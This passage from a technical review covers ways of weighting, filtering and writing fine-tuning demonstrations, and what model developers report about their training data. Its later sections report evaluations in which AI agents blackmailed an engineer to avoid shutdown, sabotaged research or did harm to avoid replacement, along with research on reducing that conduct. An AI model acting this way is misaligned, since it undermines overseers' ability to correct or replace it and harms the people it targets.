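LEOS-IL can sort actions into two groups, but it can't determine which group is the good one, because the formula describes the same data if G and B are swapped and every α_i becomes 1 − α_i. Pan and colleagues therefore ask a trusted expert to check the labels of five actions, and they flip every label if most of those five are wrong, though checking only one action worked about as well.

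ILEED uses no outside judgement of who is skilled, so it favours whichever explanation makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose the nurse always says to lean forward during a nosebleed, two volunteers always say to tilt the head back, and each gives 100 answers. ILEED can treat leaning as right and the volunteers' 200 answers as coin tosses, or tilting as right and the nurse's 100 answers as coin tosses. The second explanation makes the data about 10³⁰ times as probable. If ILEED had only this question to go on, it would give the nurse a skill of zero, and its policy would recommend tilting every time. With equal weights, a learner at temperature one would give the right advice, leaning forward, a third of the time.

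A better estimator can't determine which demonstrators are skilled from the same records, because a skilled minority and an unskilled majority can produce the same data as an unskilled minority and a skilled majority. The developer has to add some correct answers, a trusted ranking of the demonstrators, or a reward.

A single check is enough for LEOS-IL only because its model has one good behaviour and one bad one, so the labels are either all right or all wrong. If the nurse is right about nosebleeds and the volunteers are right about tents, the labels can be reversed for one subject and correct for the other. The developer then needs at least one trusted answer per subject.

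### Rewards as weights

A reward for each demonstration can serve directly as its weight. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, draw on earlier work to show why. Training on a reward maximises J(θ), the average reward R of the learner's own answers. The demonstrations come from a different policy, π_ref, so each has to count in proportion to how much more often the learner would give that answer:

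$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,R(y)\right]$$

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Putting the ratio in place of u gives, for rewards that are never negative,

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

Apart from its sign and scale, the right-hand side is the weighted loss with the reward as the weight. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training on this loss is the same as removing the wrong answers and running SFT on the rest, so filtered SFT is a rough form of reward training.

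The lower bound is rough because the inequality is exact only at u = 1, when the learner behaves just like the experts. If the learner is five times as likely as the experts to give an answer, u is 5 but 1 + log u is only 2.6. So as the learner improves on the experts, raising the lower bound does less to ensure a higher reward.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the shortfall with two levers, a left one that works half the time and a right one that always works. An expert who pulls both equally often succeeds 75 per cent of the time. After the failures are removed, two thirds of the remaining demonstrations are pulls of the right lever. SFT copies that proportion and succeeds five times in six, although it could succeed every time by pulling only the right lever. The filter removed the evidence that the left lever is worse.

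Graded scores carry more information than a pass mark. A simple way to use them is to set several thresholds and include a demonstration once for each threshold it passes. In a simulated kitchen, behaviour cloning scored 62.5 when trained on a complete set of recordings, but only 28.9 when trained on the 5 per cent kept by a filter. A policy pretrained on other recordings and fine-tuned on the filtered ones scored 45.6. Graded weights raised that to 58.2, and the method in the next subsection raised it to 61.8, so in this case better weighting only recovered performance lost through filtering.

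*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* applies the same approach to conversations in which a model chooses between answering and asking a clarifying question. It reports higher rewards and better language quality than SFT.

A score for a whole demonstration is too coarse if the demonstration contains both a mistake and its correction. Robot operators often miss a grasp and try again. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask annotators to mark the moment each correction begins. They train a model to estimate progress on the task from video, with the added rule that its estimate should fall before that moment and rise after it. Each short chunk of the recording then gets a weight based on the change r in estimated progress:

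$$w=\text{clip}\left(\frac{r-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right)$$

μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that change over the dataset, and clipping keeps the weight between 0 and 1. A chunk with average progress has a weight of one half, and a chunk two standard deviations below average has none. The learner therefore copies the recovery much more than the slip, which is what the theory of adding noise to an expert's movements recommends.

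The researchers used 30 annotated recordings per task to train the progress model, and separate sets of 80 or 200 to train the robot. The table shows success rates, in per cent, over 20 trials per task.

| Source of weights | Spoon | Blocks | Towel | Drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 60 | 45 | 50 | 10 | 41 |
| Progress model without retries | 65 | 80 | 65 | 40 | 63 |
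| Progress model with retries | 85 | 95 | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The robot had to pick up a spoon, stack blocks, fold a towel or open a drawer. Adding the retries to the progress model brought 14 more successes in 80 trials, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A convincing explanation for the gain is that the model without retries often failed to detect slips. It rated the moments before a slip above the slip itself in only 30 per cent of comparisons, against 74 per cent for the model with retries.

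### Weights from the learner's own probabilities

Scores and annotations cost money, but the learner's own probabilities are free. Qin and Springenberg use them to tighten the lower bound on the reward. Their method, iw-SFT, takes demonstrations that have passed a filter and minimises

$$L_{\text{iw}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

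where q is a slightly outdated copy of the learner. In the lever example, the learner pulls the right lever two thirds of the time after ordinary SFT, while the expert pulled it half the time. Pulls of the right lever therefore get a weight of 4/3 and pulls of the left one 2/3. Training to completion with these weights changes the ratio of right to left from 2:1 to 4:1. The next round makes it 8:1, and the learner approaches the best policy. The expert's original frequencies have restored the information that the filter threw away.

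The same multiplication applies to any bias in the filter. Suppose experts write as many flattering answers as frank ones, and reviewers approve 80 per cent of the flattering answers and 60 per cent of the frank ones. After SFT on the approved answers, the learner flatters 57 per cent of the time. After ten rounds of this weighting, it flatters about 95 per cent of the time.

In practice, iw-SFT limits how extreme the weights can become. Trained on the same 1,000 reasoning demonstrations, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.7 per cent on AIME 2024 with iw-SFT and 56.7 with SFT, a difference of three problems out of 30. On the science test GPQA Diamond, it scored 64.1 with iw-SFT and 60.6 with SFT. The researchers didn't have the probabilities of the model that wrote the demonstrations, so they used the untrained Qwen model for π_ref, which means the method they tested no longer follows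 from the derivation. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later compared iw-SFT with its own method and found that iw-SFT behaved similarly in training but performed worse in the end.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose a simpler rule, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). It weights each word by the probability that the learner currently gives it:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

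The symbol sg means that training treats the weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. When SFT is rewritten as reward training, a correction for rare matches appears, and this correction makes the updates for improbable words large. The weight cancels it.

This changes the push on a demonstrated word from 1 − p to p(1 − p), where p is its current probability:

| Demonstrated word | p | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
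|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", capital of France | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| "Lyon", capital of France | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| The correct name of a little-known mayor | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

DFT pushes "Lyon" up only a sixteenth as hard as "Paris", which protects the learner well against mistakes in the demonstrations. But it pushes the mayor's name up just as weakly, because the learner assigns it the same low probability. DFT therefore slows the learning of new facts as much as the learning of errors.

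DFT also changes what a perfect learner would do. Multiplying the gradient of log p by p gives the gradient of p, so DFT maximises the average probability of the demonstrated words instead of their average log-probability. The best policy under that objective always picks the experts' most common word. DFT therefore trains the model to follow the majority, which would otherwise require sampling at a temperature near zero. In the first-aid dataset, a learner fully trained with DFT would always recommend 20 minutes of cool water for a burn and tilting the head back for a nosebleed, even at temperature one. In a short training run, the outcome depends more on the learner's initial probabilities.

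The experiments fit this account. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) tested DFT further and added a penalty, which they call an anchor, for moving away from the original model. The first three rows below come from Wu and colleagues and the rest from Zhu and colleagues. Scores are percentages, averaged over several benchmarks except in the third row.

| Model and task | Before | SFT | DFT | DFT with anchor |
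|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 | – |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, 10,000 examples | 12.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, 100,000 examples | 12.6 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, medicine, 10,000 examples | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
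| Llama 2 7B, medicine, 100,000 examples | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

DFT clearly beat SFT in mathematics, where the model already had much of the skill, but on factual questions it left the model worse than before training. Wu and colleagues warn that DFT may also work poorly on hard examples and under-represented subjects, since these start with low probabilities. That is a serious drawback for alignment, because rare and difficult cases are often the ones that matter.

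The mathematics results may overstate the advantage. Both papers sampled answers at temperature one, which favors a model that has learned to pick the most common word over one that has kept the experts' full range of word choices. A fairer test would use the best temperature for each method.

Zhu and colleagues trace DFT's failures to a feedback loop. Words to which the model already assigns high probability get more weight, which makes them likelier still, while a growing part of the dataset has almost no effect on training. The anchor slows this loop. Its large gain in medicine probably comes from helping the model use what it had already learned in pretraining, rather than from teaching it new facts, because the model scored higher with 10,000 examples than with 100,000.

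Other researchers weight demonstrations in nearly the opposite way. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that equal weights put too much training into prompts the model has already mastered and too little into those it still gets wrong. Both positions are reasonable, because a demonstration that surprises the learner should count for less if the expert was careless and for more if the expert knows something new. The learner's probabilities alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

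### Weighting a teacher's advice

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every word the student model writes, and training normally gives all the scores equal weight. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, tested whether following the teacher helps. In each of 512 answers by Qwen3-1.7B to reasoning problems, they found the point where student and teacher differed most, replaced the student's word with the one its 4-billion-parameter teacher preferred, and had the student finish the answer. The change made a wrong answer right in 9.6 per cent of cases and a right answer wrong in 9.8 per cent.

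A stronger teacher's advice can do harm because the student may not be able to carry it out. Suppose the student has a 40 per cent chance of solving a problem from its current position. The teacher prefers an elegant method that would work for the teacher, but the student would succeed with it only 20 per cent of the time. The advantage of that advice, meaning the change in the student's chance of success, is −0.2. Sabbaghi and colleagues weight each piece of advice by its advantage, so training moves the student away from this method. They estimate the advantage's effect on training from complete answers that the student has written anyway and whether each was right, without trying out every suggestion.

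The table shows results in per cent for the same student, with separate training for mathematics and programming.

| Training | Open-Thoughts (mathematics) | AIME 2024 | HMMT | HumanEval+ (programming) | MultiPL-E (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 14.7 | 5.8 | 61.6 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 68.0 | 23.3 | 12.6 | 62.3 | 31.0 |
| Reward only | 71.8 | 22.3 | 10.6 | 64.0 | 31.1 |
| Distillation, equal weights | 73.2 | 32.1 | 16.0 | 66.5 | 33.3 |
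| Distillation plus reward | 72.8 | 25.0 | 12.1 | 66.7 | 31.0 |
| Distillation weighted by advantage | 78.4 | 35.0 | 15.8 | 68.9 | 32.5 |

Weighting by advantage beat equal weights on three of these five tests and did slightly worse on the other two. It has an unfair edge over plain distillation because it also uses the correct answers. The method that simply adds a reward to distillation uses them too but did worse on all five tests, so it matters how training combines the teacher's advice with the reward.

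Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, look for a cheaper signal. They save money by storing the student's answers and the teacher's comments once and reusing them throughout training, but this also reuses any bad comments. The teacher cannot solve some of the problems, but earlier experiments found that students can learn from a teacher's comments on such problems, so discarding all those comments would be wasteful.

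The researchers first train a temporary copy of the student only on problems that the teacher solved. They measure how this changed the probability of each word in the student's stored answers to the other problems. If the probabilities rose strongly and steadily, the answer resembles what the student learned from the teacher's successes, and the teacher's comments on it get more weight, though all comments keep some. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, this weighting raised scores on five benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.7 points compared with equal weights, for example from 66.4 to 69.1 per cent on AIME 2024. A smaller student gained 0.5 to 1.6 points.

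The gains are modest but appeared in all ten comparisons. The method relies on an answer key to sort the teacher's successes from its failures. It could also give extra weight to a bad habit that appears in both groups, because it measures similarity to the successes rather than correctness.

### Labelling quality instead

Giving bad demonstrations a low weight makes the learner copy them less often but doesn't teach it that they are bad. With three-to-one weights, the learner in the opening example still gives a wrong answer one time in five. Developers can instead keep every demonstration at full weight and add a label to each prompt for the quality of the answer. The learner then fits a separate policy for each label, and developers always supply the label for good answers when they use it. In the example, the learner would be right 90 per cent of the time with the better expert's label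 and 50 per cent with the other's.

The chess model Maia-2 works this way, with players' ratings as labels. To play well in a position that only weak players reached in its training games, it must combine what it learned about the position from those players with what it learned about skill from others. A language model would need the same ability in situations that only weak writers cover. Chess ratings are unusually trustworthy labels because they come from the results of games. If a language model's labels come from a judge that rates flattery highly, asking the model for the best answers will produce flattering ones.

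The greater risk is that the learner also becomes good at the bad behaviour. Anything in a prompt that resembles the bad label may then trigger it, either by accident or because a user has worked out what to write. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, a code-like format served as a label even though nobody had labelled the data. An explicit label would make the two behaviours even easier to separate and to trigger. That may be acceptable for demonstrations of a clumsy way to grasp a nut, but a weight of zero is safer for demonstrations that give instructions on harming someone.

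## What developers report about demonstrations in released models

Researchers who filter or reweight demonstrations usually start from a dataset someone else collected. Developers of released models also decide who writes the demonstrations, and some publish how they did it. Their reports are good evidence of what developers do and at what scale, but seldom of what caused an improvement, because a new model usually differs from the last in pretraining, demonstrations and reward training all at once. Developers also have little reason to publish the datasets that failed.

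### Hired writers

To train InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose written answers formed the core of a set of roughly 13,000 demonstrations. OpenAI chose the contractors with a test that included spotting harmful content. Even so, two contractors comparing the same answers agreed on which was better only about 73 per cent of the time. People who judge answers differently probably write them differently too, so the model was copying a mixture of standards.

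Meta had millions of public examples available for Llama 2 but set most of them aside because its researchers thought they lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. The researchers collected their own examples instead, stopping after 27,540 vetted annotations. They reported better results from this smaller set but published no figures for the comparison. They also noticed that the choice of annotation company markedly affected the trained model. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the model's answers were often as good as the human ones, so they moved more annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

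People who are paid to write answers may use a language model to produce them. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had a few dozen online crowd workers summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. These were low-paid workers doing a short task, so the rate among hired physicians or programmers could be very different. But a developer who pays for human answers to avoid a model's mistakes may unknowingly get those mistakes anyway.

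### Models as writers and screeners

More recently, developers have relied heavily on models to write and screen demonstrations. Three reports describe this in some detail. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) covers small models for phones and laptops, *Apertus* (2025) covers models from a Swiss public project, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a 501-billion-parameter model for coding and other long tasks.

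| | LFM2 | Apertus | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 5.39 million, or 9.24 million for the largest model | 3.8 or 4.18 million | Not given |
| Work by people | Screening a sample of each dataset | Reading samples of each dataset | Writing some examples about the model's identity |
| What the developers removed | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers, refusals, clichés, duplicates | Invented facts, incoherent or repetitive answers, other developers' names, restrictive licences | Guesses presented as facts, invalid tool calls, leaked instructions, shortcuts |
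| Share discarded | "A substantial portion" | Not given | Not given |

(The two totals for Apertus come from the paper's text and its table. The categories in the text add up to a third figure, about 4.6 million.)

Developers didn't report what share of demonstrations these filters discarded, so others can't tell how strict the filters were. The ZGCM-1 team compared three levels of filtering and, unusually, reported both the dataset sizes and the results.

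The step that removed the most examples from Liquid AI's collection compared their meanings to find repetition, not errors. This avoids training repeatedly on the same thing, but it also changes how common each expert answer is. If a hundred writers give the right answer and one gives a wrong one, keeping a single copy of each makes the two equally common. That would help the nurse's answer in the nosebleed example, but it would do harm wherever most writers are right.

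Liquid AI's refusal filter suits a model that should answer ordinary questions, but it can also remove examples of refusing harmful requests, which someone then has to add back. The published breakdown of the dataset has no separate category for safety.

The Apertus team judged the quality of demonstrations mainly by reading samples. They also treated human authorship as a sign of quality, which the study of crowd workers gives some reason to doubt. They removed examples containing names such as OpenAI and Anthropic so that Apertus would not pick up another model's style or misidentify its developer. Their licence rules excluded Stack Exchange and Reddit, two of LIMA's sources.

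They tested the licence filter on Tulu 3, an existing collection. The average over 13 benchmarks fell from 46.6 to 43.5 per cent. (The paper's text gives 44.3 and 41.7, which match its column for a single benchmark.) The entire drop came from two versions of the knowledge test MMLU, with scores falling from 53.8 to 39.1 per cent on one and from 51.3 to 25.3 on the stricter one. The average on the other 11 benchmarks was 45.5 per cent without the filter and 45.6 with it. The filter may therefore have removed examples that taught the model how to format an answer, rather than examples that taught it knowledge.

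Checking the screening models against people has its own limits. To choose a model for picking out ideologically controversial prompts, the Apertus team compared candidates with 800 labels from volunteers at two universities. The best setup matched the human labels 73 per cent of the time. But two volunteers agreed with each other only 66 per cent of the time, so a higher score would not necessarily have meant a better screener. According to the original report, the team used this model on prompts for the stage after SFT, but *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) places its use in the preparation of the SFT data.

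### Demonstrations fitted to the learner

Reflection generated many of Beam's demonstrations with earlier versions of Beam. This makes it easier to fit the demonstrations to what Beam has already learned, which human writers can't see.

To find out what the model knew, Reflection's researchers asked an earlier version factual questions, 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. If no attempt was right and most were abstentions, they used an abstention as the demonstration. If no attempt was wrong and most were right, they used a right answer. The set had about two abstentions for every correct answer. The researchers needed these demonstrations because the model rarely abstained on its own, and reward training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs.

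They also give a formula for how reward training changes the habits that demonstrations leave behind. If p is the share of answers that show some behaviour and L is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), then

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p\,(1-p)$$

In this formula, g is how many standard deviations higher the behaviour's rewards are than those of other answers to the same prompt, and κη is a constant that the researchers fitted on one training run. By this formula, the log-odds of a behaviour present in half of the answers change about 25 times as fast as those of a behaviour present in one per cent. If g is near zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was after SFT.

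Faulty arithmetic lowers reward, so this fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning repaired it. The researchers report that the formula correctly predicted whether reward training would spread or suppress particular misbehaviours. Across 318 runs, a related formula's predicted gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

### How much of the data shows aligned conduct

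Safety examples make up 1.62 per cent of the demonstrations for the version of Beam that Reflection trained for good conduct, but only 0.18 per cent of the tokens, because they are short. Apertus was trained on 226 examples about its charter, which states the principles its developers want it to follow. These make up about one in 18,500 of its demonstrations, although another collection of 46,808 examples mixes safety with ordinary chat.

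A small share of safety examples may be enough if they are well chosen. Reflection collected its safety examples in rounds. In each round it trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the next dataset. A model given the safety policy wrote several candidate answers. A judge model discarded the bad ones, and another model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then trained its model on the results without including the policy.

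In some of these conversations, the assistant has already given harmful answers, and the learner trains only on the last turn, where the assistant recovers. This is similar to the robot experiments with disturbed demonstrations.

The effect of these examples is hard to separate from that of later training. Reward training after SFT raised the model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3 per cent in relative terms and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5 per cent. Reflection then merged this model with one trained for coding and reasoning, which lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4 per cent and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9 per cent. The released Beam therefore ended up within about 4 per cent of the SFT model on both measures.

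### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of training on demonstrations of good conduct. In its tests, Claude works autonomously in a fictional company and can do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

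In a longer account also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in what the training data covered. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data consisted of chats without tool use. The researchers tried to close the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of demonstrations. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

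| Demonstrations | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more discussion of values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

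The training examples for the second row all showed the assistant behaving well in situations very similar to the test, yet training on them prevented only about a third of the misconduct. For the next row, the researchers generated answers using a prompt with instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. These answers were more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong.

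Training on the advice data improved Claude's behaviour when it acted autonomously, even though in these examples the user has the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. The trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader set of automated tests, whereas training on scenarios like the original tests hadn't reduced misconduct on the broader set. A developer who used only the original tests would have missed this difference. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 itself was trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

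Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the advice data and learned from it, so the improvement didn't come from a more capable expert. It came largely from a last step in which the model rewrote each answer while looking at the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The learner never saw that text. This resembles the nurse who answers with a patient's records open, but it is less likely to mislead the learner. Unlike patient records, the constitution stays the same from one example to the next, so a learner can absorb its principles.

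Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The results support this, but the extra instructions and rewrites could have changed the tone, length and detail of the answers as well as their reasons. The 19 per cent in the last row is also puzzling, because those answers came from a model with similar instructions in its prompt. A stricter test would keep the decisions and answer lengths the same but swap in reasons from unrelated dilemmas, as other researchers did with maze reasoning traces.

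The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. In one experiment, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent after training on a large set of these. Models learned the facts less well when the researchers turned documents into questions and answers. The researchers suspect that answering questions about unfamiliar material teaches a model to make things up.

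In a smaller experiment, the better-behaved models remained better behaved throughout later reward training. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at other sizes.

### The same demonstrations, different values

A set of demonstrations can fit more than one principle. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the same chats, in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on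 politics. Better demonstrations of the cheese preferences couldn't have settled which value to learn, because both explanations fitted them perfectly.

The researchers then used the method on a more serious problem. In the tests, each model acted as a company's email agent, received information that it might be replaced, and could do harm to prevent it. Qwen2.5-32B initially did harm in 68 per cent of tests. Demonstrations with written reasoning reduced this to 48 per cent, and documents followed by demonstrations reduced it to 5 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54 per cent to 14 per cent with demonstrations and to 7 per cent with both. The demonstrations were single-turn chats, while the tests involved autonomous work. The documents were closer to the tests because they explained why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement.

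Documents helped most when demonstrations were scarce. As the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3-32B trained only on demonstrations with reasoning eventually did about as well as when it was trained on the documents first.

Li and colleagues started with documents about five rules and added either the reasons for each rule or many more detailed rules, keeping the amount of training text equal. Both additions reduced misconduct, but reasons worked better against one failure, in which a model distorts its own safety rules to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with reasons and to 12 per cent with more rules.

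### Tracing a change to its cause

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe a more controlled test than most developers publish. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on 7.4 million conversations, about a third of which included reasoning traces from larger models, and another copy on the same prompts and final answers without the traces.

The model trained with traces could reason before it answered, and scored 7 to 18 points higher on mathematics tests. But it scored 12 to 14 points lower on two tests of following instructions, mostly because about a quarter of its traces got stuck repeating text and never reached an answer. Every demonstrated trace had reached a conclusion that matched its answer, so filtering for correct conclusions was not enough to prevent the repetition. The traces also made the model slightly worse at image tasks when it had to answer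 directly.

The same team misjudged the cause of another result. In a final training stage, a judge model compared the learner's answers with the Apertus charter and wrote suggestions. The team then trained the learner to match the word probabilities it would have given if shown those suggestions, a form of on-policy distillation. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model but made the 70-billion-parameter model worse at mathematics, so the team left the stage out of its release. After the release, the team found that two training runs had used inconsistent settings for splitting text into tokens. Once this was fixed, training was stable and the larger model followed the charter slightly better.
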